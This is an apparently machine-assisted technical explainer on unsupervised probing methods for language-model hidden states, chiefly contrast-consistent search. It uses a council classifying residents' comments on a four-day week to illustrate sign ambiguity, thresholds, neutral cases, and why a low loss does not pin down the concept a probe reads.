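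Clustering is the only one of these methods that might remove the boss's opinion. It helped with Alice's opinion because hers appeared in the same place and in one of two fixed forms, so the texts were easy to group by it. Residents quote bosses, neighbours and union officials in their own words. If the clusters follow topics such as small businesses or childcare, each will contain quoted opinions on both sides, and normalising within them will leave those opinions in the data. If the clusters follow quoted opinions, they will probably follow the residents' own opinions too, and the method could remove both.

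If 400 of the 3,000 comments come from supporters who quote an opponent to answer him, and the head counts all 400 as opponents but classifies every other comment correctly, its accuracy is 87%. It would look like a good stance head to the council despite those errors.

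## Setting the sign, the threshold and the neutral case

After training, the council has a readout direction and a score for every comment. To count supporters, it must still decide which end of the direction means "for", where to put the dividing line, and what to do with comments that take no side.

### Why training cannot set the sign

Replacing $w$ with $-w$ and $b$ with $-b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$, because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The consistency loss of the reversed head is

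$$\left((1 - p^+) + (1 - p^-) - 1\right)^2 = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2$$

which is what it was before. The symmetric confidence loss uses the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, and the reversal only reorders these four numbers. The reversed head therefore has exactly the same loss, although it calls every supporter an opponent.

The original confidence loss is slightly lower for whichever of the two heads gives lower probabilities. This depends only on whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than one, which is unrelated to who supports the four-day week.

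Closed-form solutions also leave the sign undetermined, since an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves a slightly stronger result for directions computed from pairs of true and false statements. The matrix $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$ stays the same if any single difference $d_i$ changes sign, so swapping the true and false labels within any of the pairs leaves the axis unchanged, and only one sign for the whole dataset remains to be determined.

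The same sign may not work for every wording, though. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction Vicidomini computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A value that far below 0.5 means the direction still separated true negated statements from false ones but ranked them backwards. If the council adds a template about keeping the five-day week, it should check the sign for that template separately.

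### Four ways to set the sign

| Remedy | Outside information | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better sign on test labels | Labels for the test set | Inflated accuracy |
| Anchor texts | A few texts of known stance | Anchors that also differ in tone |
| The model's zero-shot answers | The model's replies | Replies that are mostly wrong |
| Conjunctions | A rule of logic | A head that fails on compound claims |

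Burns and colleagues used test labels, and Canavan and colleagues similarly kept whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. This is convenient in a benchmark, but it helps even a head that guesses. The number of correct guesses among $n$ examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, and choosing the better sign turns every result below one half into one above it. The expected accuracy is then approximately

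$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

This comes to 54% for 100 balanced examples and 52% for 400, the size of most test sets in the 2022 study. The bonus hardly affects an accuracy of 90%, but it could account for much of the 3 points above chance in a reported 53%. Heads with random weights can gain more than this, because their readings follow real features of the text.

Mallen, Belrose and colleagues set the sign more strictly. They chose it using labelled validation examples from the same source as the training data, and kept it when they moved to harder questions or to prompts containing "Bob". A head that reverses on the new questions then scores below 0.5, whereas choosing the sign again would hide the reversal.

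Anchors are the most practical remedy for the council. It can write a few comments whose stance is obvious, such as "I fully support the four-day week", and see which end of the direction they fall on. If the head is right about 80% of the time once it has the correct sign, a majority vote of five anchors gives that sign 94% of the time, and nine anchors give it 98% of the time. For a head that is right only 60% of the time, nine anchors give the correct sign just 73% of the time. (These figures assume that the anchors are as hard as ordinary comments and that the errors are independent. Plain anchors should be easier.)

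The anchors should include furious supporters and polite opponents. If every supporter is friendly and every opponent is angry, the anchors will set the sign of a tone head just as readily as that of a stance head. The council should also normalise the anchors with the means from its 3,000 comments. If the council instead subtracted the mean of a few anchors who were all supporters, it would remove the stance it wants to check.

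The council can set the sign without human labels by asking the model about every comment zero-shot and keeping the sign that agrees with more of the replies. This can work even when the replies are poor. On GPT-J, calibrated prompting averaged 56.0% accuracy and CCS 61.7%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on $0.617 \times 0.56 + 0.383 \times 0.44 = 51.4\%$ of comments, which over 3,000 comments would give the right sign about 94% of the time. However, if the prompt leads the model to reply as an opponent of the plan would, most replies could be wrong, and the sign would then be wrong for every comment. The method is therefore least reliable when the model's replies are in doubt, which is also when there is most reason to use an unlabelled head.

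Claims joined by "and" or "or" can set the sign without labels or replies. Burns and colleagues propose this in an appendix as possible in principle. Suppose the head puts the claims "Resident A is for" and "Resident B is for" in different groups. Whichever sign is correct, one claim is true and the other is false, so "Both residents are for" must be false and "At least one resident is for" must be true. If the head scores the first compound claim higher than the second, its sign is reversed. Negation can't reveal this because it works the same way when true and false are swapped everywhere, whereas the swap exchanges "and" with "or".

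*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) uses conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised, but writing a few anchors is much easier. The method depends on the head also working on compound claims, and the evidence for that is mixed. *CCS on compound sentences*, which covers about 500 evaluations on TruthfulQA, reports that heads trained on simple sentences were unlikely to transfer to compound ones on Llama 2 70B, though Llama 3 70B showed some transfer. The method also complicates normalisation. Every "both" claim built this way is false, so subtracting the mean of those claims alone would remove the signal. The council would have to normalise them together with an equal number of "at least one" claims.

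### When most residents agree

An unequal split can mislead the search for a direction before the question of sign even comes up. If a share $q$ of the comments is in favour, a stance feature with values of +1 and −1 has a mean of $2q - 1$ and a variance of

$$1 - (2q - 1)^2 = 4q(1 - q)$$

A competing feature that equals $+k$ for half the comments and $-k$ for the other half keeps its full variance of $k^2$. The last column shows the value of $k$ at which this variance matches that of stance.

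| Share in favour | Variance of stance | Matching strength $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.2 |

With 90% support, difference PCA picks an evenly split feature over stance if the feature is more than 60% as strong as stance. In a balanced set, the feature would have to be stronger than stance.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports what happened when CCS was tested on some of the models and datasets from the 2022 study after some examples with one of the two answers were removed. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, an inference dataset, the fall was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90. CCS still performed surprisingly well on some datasets despite the imbalance.

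Subtracting the wrong mean shifts all the scores along a given direction by the same amount. This can put comments on the wrong side of the threshold but can't change their order, which is all that AUROC depends on. Since AUROC fell, the heads must also have found worse directions. Some of the damage may come from having fewer training examples after one answer is removed.

Canavan and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, complicate this account. CCS did much worse after training on only correct solutions but, to their surprise, not after training on only incorrect ones. Difference PCA showed the same pattern. The two methods use different objectives, so the cause is probably in the hidden states rather than the CCS loss.

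Incorrect solutions may vary more than correct ones. If half of the incorrect solutions are at −0.5 on the truth axis and half at −2.5, subtracting the mean leaves values of +1 and −1, the same variance as in a balanced set. If all the correct solutions are at +1, subtracting the mean leaves them all at zero. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, an unbalanced set is less of a problem when the majority differ in degree. Residents who favour the four-day week probably differ in this way, with views ranging from "worth a try" to "long overdue".

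Even then, the council would have only a direction. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with labels and measured AUROC, so their result doesn't show where to divide supporters from opponents.

### Moving the threshold

After normalisation, the difference $w \cdot (\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-))$ averages zero over the comments, whatever the true level of support. A threshold at zero therefore suits only a set balanced between support and opposition. The Alignment Forum post illustrates this with a diagram in which only a third of the answers are positive, and accuracy falls to 66.7% even along the correct direction.

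Suppose three comments have differences along the stance direction of 1 for a supporter, −0.5 for a mild opponent and −3.5 for a strong one. Normalisation subtracts the mean, −1, which changes the values to 2, 0.5 and −2.5. The mild opponent now counts as a supporter.

In the council's case, the error would inflate the minority's share. With 90% support and stance values of ±1, supporters have a difference of 0.4 and opponents a difference of −3.6. If everything else in the comments adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the supporters would fall below zero. The council would report 59% support instead of 90%, and only 69% of the readings would be right. Moving the threshold to −1.6, halfway between the groups, would raise accuracy to 98%.

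Calibrated prompting can have the same problem, because it splits its predictions evenly. If 90% of residents are in favour, at least 40% of the predictions must be wrong.

The council could set the threshold at a gap between two clusters of scores, but there may be no visible gap if many comments are lukewarm. It could also use the midpoint between the average scores of the supporting and opposing anchors, provided that the anchors express their views about as strongly as real residents do. If a survey gives a good estimate of $q$, the council could instead choose the threshold that reproduces it.

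### Comments that take no side

If a resident writes only "When does the consultation close?", the most accurate output would be a low probability for both endings, but the CCS loss penalises that output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, and Burns and colleagues list handling answers that are not clear-cut as one of the extensions left for future work.

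The head cannot easily give some comments high confidence and others low confidence. As *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out, the confidence of a linear head depends only on the size of its weights. If a neutral comment has totals of 0.3 and −0.3 for its two endings, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43. Multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the loss for clear supporters and opponents, but it also changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, so a tiny leaning, perhaps due to a stray word, looks like a firm opinion.

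Unequal groups make this worse. When 90% of comments are supportive, normalisation moves a comment with a stance of zero to −0.8, so the head classifies it as opposed. Neutral comments, such as questions about the closing date, would then add to the count of opponents.

Burns himself has written that the confidence loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want". He first doubted that conjunctions and disjunctions could replace it, then added that the idea had a reasonable chance of working.

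Canavan and colleagues tested how confident such methods are on questions without a correct answer. They mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and scored both with Llama 3.1 70B. A good method for reading truth would give the political claims intermediate scores. If $G$ stands for the maths scores and $P$ for the political ones, their measure of relative confidence is

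$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Relative confidence is 0.5 if both sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 1 if the political scores cluster around the mean of the maths scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but all those that achieved this without labels on the target task had a relative confidence below 0.6. By this measure, they were about as confident on political claims as on maths.

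The measure also falls when the two means are far apart. With variances of 1 for maths and 0.1 for politics, it is 0.91 if the means are equal but 0.32 if they differ by 2. CCS failed partly because it separated the maths problems from the political claims, which put their means far apart. Bootstrapped prompting, which feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as examples, ranked the maths solutions well but spread the political claims widely.

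For someone studying the model's own stance, a decisive score on a political claim might not be an error. The score could reflect the answer the model would give if asked for its view, or it could reflect the claim's political leaning. The experiment does not separate the two.

### Abstaining, and a separate head for relevance

The simplest way to abstain is to leave out comments whose averaged probability $\tilde{p}$ is close to 0.5. This misses neutral comments to which the head assigns a probability near 0 or 1. It also treats undecided pairs such as (0.52, 0.48) the same as contradictory ones such as (0.95, 0.93), so the council should look at both probabilities as well as $\tilde{p}$.

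Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue against using a single axis for this problem. They tested 16 open models on statements that were true, false or neither. The third group used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A two-way head confidently classified many of these as true or false. When the researchers trained a separate head for each category, they found that "neither" had its own signal rather than lying midway between true and false. Statements about invented cities differ from comments by residents without an opinion, but the result is a reason to doubt that neutral comments lie at the midpoint of a stance direction.

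They also used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The method measures how poorly the correct label can score on labelled examples, then sets a cut-off so that the set contains the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains both "for" and "against", the council should abstain. The guarantee requires labels, and it holds only if the new comments resemble the labelled ones.

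A separate relevance head would first detect whether a comment takes any position on the four-day week, and the stance head would score only the comments that do. The council could build the relevance head with the method in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), which pairs ambiguous sentences with clear ones and averages the differences between their hidden states. The council could write pairs such as "I read about the four-day week" and "I support the four-day week", with equal numbers of supporting and opposing versions so that stance cancels out of the average. This takes a few dozen written examples but no labels for the 3,000 comments. The council knows which sentence in each pair is neutral, so it also knows the sign of the relevance direction.

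The council should run the relevance head before it trains the stance head, because neutral comments would otherwise shift the means used for normalisation. Some comments will still be borderline, such as "I'd like to see the costs first", which could be a neutral request or a polite objection. The council would do better to have someone read these than to force them into a for-or-against label.

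## Why a low loss does not identify the concept

Suppose the council has settled the sign, the threshold and the neutral comments, and its head has a near-zero loss even on held-out comments. The head could still be reading something other than stance, because heads that read other properties can reach the same loss. Laurito and colleagues note that at least two directions can satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the head can be any function of the text, every yes-or-no property satisfies the loss.

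### Any yes-or-no property has a perfect head

Let $h_i$ be 1 if comment $i$ has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be support for the four-day week, a mention of Fridays, or the result of a coin flip. Now take a head that outputs $p_i^+ = h_i$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h_i$. Its two losses are

$$(h_i + (1 - h_i) - 1)^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h_i,\, 1 - h_i)^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because one of $h_i$ and $1 - h_i$ is always zero. No loss can be lower, so this head is optimal. Its averaged probability is $\frac{1}{2}(h_i + 1 - (1 - h_i)) = h_i$, which is the property itself.

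With labels, a coin-flip head would be easy to detect because about half of its readings would be wrong. The CCS loss, however, compares each comment only with its own second version, so only the shared weights connect the readings of different comments.

### Any head can become another at the same loss

Real heads are never perfect, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect ones. They take any trained head and any other labelling of the comments, and construct a new head. The new head keeps both probabilities for a comment if the original reading agrees with the new label, and replaces each probability $p$ with $1 - p$ if it doesn't. This replacement is the sign reversal from the previous section, applied to one comment at a time. It flips the comment's reading but leaves its consistency loss and symmetric confidence loss unchanged, so the new head's readings match the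 new labels and its loss is exactly the same as the original head's.

The table shows how a head that correctly classifies the stance of four comments can be converted into one whose outputs match coin flips instead. Each pair of numbers gives $p^+$ and $p^-$.

| Comment | Stance head | Coin | Coin head | Loss under either head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give us the four-day week already, you cowards" | (0.9, 0.2) for | for | (0.9, 0.2) for | 0.02 |
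| "Let them have the day" | (0.8, 0.1) for | against | (0.2, 0.9) against | 0.02 |
| "A kind idea, but please drop it" | (0.3, 0.9) against | for | (0.7, 0.1) for | 0.05 |
| "We'll never get an answer on a Friday again" | (0.1, 0.7) against | against | (0.1, 0.7) against | 0.05 |

Both heads have a mean loss of 0.035, but the coin head gets only two stances right. Four comments can be labelled in 16 ways, and for each of these there is a head with this loss.

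### What a linear head can express

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their proofs don't show that a linear head can express these solutions, or that training would find them. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on anyone claiming that linear heads find knowledge, since nobody has shown why they should find that rather than many other things.

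The $n$ comments produce $2n$ hidden states. If the sample is small enough that each state contains more than $2n$ numbers, typically no state is a weighted sum of the others. A linear head can then assign any combination of scores to the states.

Subtracting the means takes away a little of this freedom. The centred "for" states add up to zero, so their scores must also add up to zero, and the same holds for the "against" states. There are no other restrictions. Suppose a labelling puts $k$ comments on the "for" side and $n - k$ on the "against" side. The head can assign these scores, with a bias of zero:

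| Label | Score of the "for" ending | Score of the "against" ending |
|---|---|---|
| For ($k$ comments) | $M/k$ | $-M/k$ |
| Against ($n - k$ comments) | $-M/(n-k)$ | $M/(n-k)$ |

Each column adds up to zero, as required. As $M$ grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the loss approaches zero. The argument fails only when every comment has the same label, because scores that are all positive cannot add up to zero. A bias would not help, since it shifts both endings in the same direction.

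A linear head can therefore fit $2^n - 2$ of the $2^n$ possible labellings. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this holds for any set of up to 2,047 comments. Some of these heads need very large weights, which weight decay or a limited number of training steps would rule out.

### Why more comments help only against chance

The council's 3,000 comments produce 6,000 hidden states, more than the 4,096 numbers in each, so a head can no longer set every score separately. But a reading depends only on the sign of $w \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states for comment $i$'s two endings, and matching signs is easier than matching exact scores. Every labelling of the 3,000 comments that uses both classes still has a direction that reproduces it.

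When the number of comments $n$ comfortably exceeds the width $d$ of the hidden states, a standard counting result gives the share of labellings that some direction can reproduce. If the differences are in general position, this share equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. For a width of 4,096, the share is one half at 8,192 comments and below one in $10^{15}$ at 9,000. A low loss requires more than correct signs, so random labellings stop allowing a low loss at a somewhat smaller number of comments.

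Adding more comments helps rule out a coin-flip labelling, because each new comment has an even chance of contradicting it, but it does not rule out a real competing feature such as tone. If the model shifts its hidden state along one direction whenever the answer fits the tone of the comment, a head that reads this direction will fit most new comments, whether there are 300 or 300,000. Held-out loss can therefore reveal a coin-flip labelling but may not reveal that a head tracks tone instead of stance.

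In a large sample, a property of the comments can produce a low loss only if it changes the effect of the answer word. Tone and quoted opinions could easily do this. A mention of Fridays, by contrast, cancels out if the model encodes it identically in both hidden states.

### What training prefers

The 2022 experiments suggest that training does not pick at random among the labellings with low loss. Burns and colleagues trained on at most 600 examples per dataset, or 1,200 hidden states per template, and each GPT-J hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. By the counting argument, almost every labelling was therefore available at a loss near zero. If training had picked one at random, accuracy would have been about 50%, plus a point or two from choosing the better sign afterwards. CCS averaged 61.7% on GPT-J and scored much higher on some datasets.

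The preference for correct labellings must have come from something other than the value of the loss, probably the training procedure, which starts from small random weights and reaches prominent directions more easily than obscure ones. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues treat the success of CCS as an empirical claim about inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one of many possible solutions. Those biases can favour stance when it is prominent, but they can also favour a planted word or a character's opinion, which heads learned in several of the researchers' experiments.

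### Twenty directions or one

For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger looked for other solutions. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, he trained up to 20 CCS heads in sequence, requiring each new head's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The heads classified answers as correct or incorrect on question-answering and sentiment datasets. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small with UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

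Roger then used labels to find the direction from the mean hidden state of wrong answers to the mean hidden state of right answers. When he removed this single direction from all the hidden states, the accuracy of both CCS and heads trained with labels fell to about 50%.

A small example shows how these results are compatible. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1, 1) when the answer fits and (−1, −1, −1) when it doesn't. A head can use any one of the three numbers, so three perpendicular directions each give perfect accuracy. Deleting the first number leaves the other two intact. Removing the direction (1, 1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 0) in both cases, so no head can separate them.

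Schouten and Bloem distinguish a direction that classifies texts from the direction that turns one member of a contrast pair into the other. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is enough to classify the texts, but only (1, 1, 1) turns one member into the other. CCS searches only for a direction that separates the texts, so it need not find the one whose removal erases the information.

Burns replied under Roger's post that two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space should have many boundaries between them. He cared about how many directions gave *different* classifications, and he took the removal result as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Roger had estimated that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, because combinations of the 20 directions were often good candidates too, but no choice is needed if they all classify the texts identically.

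Burns's explanation is plausible, but the removal result supports it less than he suggests. A commenter pointed out that the drop may simply follow from linear algebra. Once the mean difference is removed, right and wrong answers have the same mean along every remaining direction, so a linear head usually can't separate them, whatever the data. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, but noted exceptions where extreme values distort the means.

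The drop to chance can happen even when stance and tone are distinct features. Suppose each is ±1 on its own axis, tone matches stance 80% of the time, and both axes have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A head that reads the stance axis predicts stance with 84% accuracy, and one that reads the tone axis does so with 70% accuracy. Projecting out the difference between the two stance means leaves a direction that is only 52% accurate.

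Comparing the readings comment by comment would be a better test of Burns's explanation. Two heads with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of texts, so they must have classified most examples in Roger's data the same way. For the council, 17% would be 510 comments, which could include many of those from residents who quote an opponent.

### How many features behave like truth?

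Burns expected that truth would be one of only a few features that satisfy the consistency conditions. If so, one could list the candidates and use a little extra information to choose among them, since ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 candidates. Farquhar and colleagues dispute each step of this argument.

The model's own knowledge may not be among the features that a head could find. A head that reads the beliefs of a simulated character could match the answer key as well as one that reads the model's knowledge, if the character and the people who wrote the key agree on most questions. Burns concedes that nobody knows whether the recovered feature corresponds to a model's beliefs, and doubts that current models have beliefs in any deep sense. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues goes further and argues that a model trained only to predict human text contains simulated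 writers and no separate knowledge of its own.

The number of candidates is less certain. Representing a particular person's opinions does little to help a model predict text unless the text mentions that person, which suggests there are few candidates. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help to predict text from the internet. Models can also store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly (superposition). Both arguments could be right if few opinions are active in any one prompt but many are active across all prompts.

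Farquhar and colleagues say they have no solid empirical evidence against a short list. They tried to show that CCS can detect political opinions, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, and propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The heads were inconsistent and inaccurate. Possible reasons include a weak model, a bug in the code, and heads that did not generalise from the training texts to the texts used to interpret them. Most of the team still put the probability of their hypothesis at 90–95%, though one put it at 75%. That confidence must rest mainly on their conceptual argument, since the experiment supports neither side.

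In the paper's successful experiments, the heads learned the stated opinion of a character called Alice. Even there, the paper acknowledges, the heads may have detected only whether the word for her opinion matched the answer word.

Listing the candidates would also be difficult. Roger's search produced 20 directions without showing how many concepts they represented or when to stop. The list could grow very long even without any simulated people. Suppose the model stores the fit between comment and answer on a separate axis for each of ten topics. A head could read stance correctly for childcare and backwards for opening hours, with no change in its loss. Since the sign can flip separately for each topic, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and only one reads stance correctly on all ten topics.

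Farquhar and colleagues expect the plausible candidate features to agree wherever people can check the answer and to differ where they can't. They would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge was among the recovered features.

### When several people hold opinions

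With factual questions, a head that reads the wrong person's beliefs is often still accurate. If two people agree on 95% of the statements, a head that reads one of them perfectly is 95% accurate for the other. We can't rely on such agreement for opinions about a four-day week, since a text often mentions people because they disagree. The resident, the boss and an imagined typical reader can each be for or against it, and a head that reads any one of their opinions can satisfy the consistency loss equally well.

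When two people disagree about every statement, a single direction can represent both of their opinions. If the council studies statements about the four-day week instead of residents' comments, a factory owner may reject every statement that a union organiser accepts. A head that reads the organiser's opinion then reads the owner's when its sign is reversed. The loss does not determine the sign, so it does not determine whose opinion the head reads.

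For the residents' comments, Burns's expectation of a short list of candidates seems reasonable. The template asks about the resident, so the model is likely to compute that person's stance at the answer word, and perhaps the stance of anyone the comment quotes. The council can separate these candidates by reading a few comments in which a resident answers an opponent and checking whose opinion the head's output matches. This takes perhaps a dozen labels rather than 3,000.

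The model's own stance, however, has no answer key, so the objection from Farquhar and colleagues applies in full. Even if the list held only two candidates, such as the factory owner's opinion and the organiser's, the council could not tell which was also the model's.

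## Stronger features and prompt wording that capture the head

Many features can satisfy the training objective, so experiments are needed to find out which one a head learns. Farquhar and colleagues planted competing features in prompts and checked which ones the heads learned. They ran CCS, difference PCA and k-means on Chinchilla, T5 (11 billion parameters) and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions).

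### Two random words

In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used IMDb film reviews, with sentiment as the intended concept. They added a full stop and one more word after the answer word, "positive" or "negative". The added word was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, and it was the same for both members of a contrast pair.

On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompts. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment was about 50%, which is chance. Difference PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead, and a substantial number of CCS seeds did so with 100% accuracy. The hidden states still contained sentiment information. In a plot of their first three principal components, the reviews grouped by sentiment, but less clearly than by the extra word.

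It is surprising that CCS can learn this feature, because a head that detected only "Banana" would give both endings of a banana review a probability near one, which the consistency loss penalises. A commenter raised this problem under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, and a co-author replied that the head responds to a combination of the two words. It gives a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. Subtracting the means does not remove such combined features.

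The co-author also suggested that a model might compute such combinations after a yes-or-no answer because judging whether "No" is correct requires combining that word with the statement before it. The co-author called this speculation, and the paper does not include the plots that support it.

In DBpedia, a collection of short texts to sort by topic, the correct choice was a more prominent feature in Chinchilla than the extra word. Difference PCA and k-means still classified the topics well, while CCS sometimes classified by the extra word instead. On T5, every unlabelled method was near chance on DBpedia, even though a head trained with labels could do the task.

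The post warns that real datasets may contain less obvious patterns than an added "Banana", such as questions that happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". The council's web form might add "Submitted online" to some comments, while a clerk types "Received by post" under the others. A head could then sort the comments by how they arrived. If older residents tend to write letters and also tend to oppose the plan, the result would look like a plausible split by stance.

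### Alice's stated opinion

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice, an expert at classifying film reviews. Each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is" and the answer word.

On Chinchilla, the heads predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment of the review poorly. CCS was more uniform here than with the random words, and changing the layer did not solve the problem. Heads on T5-FLAN-XXL followed Alice's opinion reliably only after Farquhar and colleagues repeated it in several sentences, such as "She says it's clearly positive". They suspect that extra training on instructions made this model more resistant.

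| Model | Effect of the random word | Mentions of Alice's opinion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Captured difference PCA, k-means and many CCS seeds | One |
| T5 | Similar on two of three datasets, with lower accuracies | One |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | Weaker, with CCS varying by seed | Several |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may detect only whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the answer word. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the ending "positive" matches and "negative" does not, so this experiment cannot distinguish a head that detects matches from one that represents what Alice believes.

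The prompt also gave a reason to follow Alice: "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A model that takes this literally should predict that the speaker in "I think it is" will repeat Alice's answer, regardless of the review. In that case, the head would be reading the speaker's answer correctly, and the mistake would be to treat that answer as the sentiment of the review.

Both explanations matter to the council. In the comment about the boss and email, a head might represent the boss's opinion. But when a resident writes "My boss is against it, which tells you it's a good idea", a head could also get the resident's stance wrong by responding only to the word "against".

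### An opinion that Alice never states

Word matching cannot explain the next result, because Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia texts, half of them about companies. Each prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics. She answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company". The prompt then gave a new text and two topics to choose from.

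A head that predicts Alice's opinion is wrong on company texts and right on the others, so its overall accuracy is 50% with either sign. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the sign using only the non-company texts.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS seeds gave Alice's answer on company texts, while the rest gave the correct topic. Accuracy on the other topics stayed fairly high, which rules out the simpler explanation that the head merely avoided the word "Company". For texts about other topics, the wrong option came at random from the 13 remaining topics, so it was "Company" only 1 time in 13. A head that merely avoided that word would have to guess on the rest, and would be right on only about $\frac{1}{13} + \frac{12}{13} \times \frac{1}{2} = 54\%$ of these texts.

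Difference PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, although the hidden states formed four clusters that a head could divide either by topic or by Alice's answer. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high for both kinds of text. An implied opinion is therefore less likely to mislead the head than a stated one, at least in these models.

T5's CCS heads failed whether or not Alice was anti-capitalist. They did much better on company texts than on the others, where they reached only about 60%, and seem to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company. Half of the texts were about companies, so the researchers had created a large, evenly split feature just by choosing which texts to include. The council would create a similar one if it combined 1,500 comments from its own staff with 1,500 from the public.

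### Three templates for the same questions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested three TruthfulQA templates that a researcher might choose in good faith. The plain template gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" template began with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" template included the same instructions but described them as given to a Professor Smith.

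On Chinchilla, the plain template gave the worst accuracy, especially with difference PCA and k-means. The literal version also did better than the plain one, so the prompt did not need the professor to improve accuracy. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5 was mostly at chance. Laurito and colleagues later found a gain of 13 points for difference PCA on Mistral-7B.

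Farquhar and colleagues call the instructions an irrelevant aspect of the prompt, since a statement is equally true with or without them. But the instructions may still affect how the model judges the statement. TruthfulQA works because models tend to repeat popular errors, and an instruction to avoid myths could change whether the model evaluates an answer as a careful reader would or as a typical internet user would. The head may be detecting the same kind of judgement each time, even though the model's verdict changes.

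The practical problem is the same in either case. The post by Farquhar and colleagues notes that the default prompt is not a safe choice, because it was the worst of the three. The council might add the sentence "Residents are often sarcastic, so work out what each one really wants." This could help the model with the comment about the boss or make it find sarcasm in sincere comments. If the two templates gave 64% and 55% support, the council would have no labels to check which figure was more accurate.

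Using many templates does not reliably solve this. Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several on their standard tasks and found no major effect. On IMDb with Chinchilla, the single template performed slightly better and varied less between seeds.

### Sentiment in a test of causal reasoning

COPA asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem ran the difference form of their method on COPA with Llama-2-7B, and the top direction reached only 53% accuracy. They then read the questions whose two choices had the most extreme scores on that direction. The high-scoring choices described something bad, and the low-scoring ones described something comparatively good.

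| Premise | High-scoring choice | Low-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. (Effect?) | His guests went hungry. (3.23) | His guests were gracious. (−2.25) |
| The smoke alarm went off. (Cause?) | I burnt my dinner. (3.06) | I lit a candle. (−2.18) |
| The shirt shrunk. (Cause?) | I poured bleach on it. (1.69) | I put it in the dryer. (−2.16) |

The sensible answer is the worse event in the smoke alarm example but the better one in the dinner guests and shirt examples, so a sentiment head's accuracy is about chance. The scores were small when neither choice was good or bad news. For example, after "I pushed the gas pedal", the choices about the car accelerating and the car door opening scored 0.04 and 0.33.

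The second direction's 70% accuracy shows that the model represented something close to the intended concept, but less prominently than sentiment. Difference PCA showed the same pattern, with 54% accuracy for its first component and 71% for its second. The pattern also held on RTE, where CCS had failed, with 49% for the first component and 68% for the second. Schouten and Bloem did not report what the first component tracked on RTE. Without labels, they would have had no reason to prefer the second component on either dataset.

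They interpreted the COPA direction by reading extreme examples. They did not measure how well the direction predicts sentiment across the whole dataset, but the examples are hard to explain any other way.

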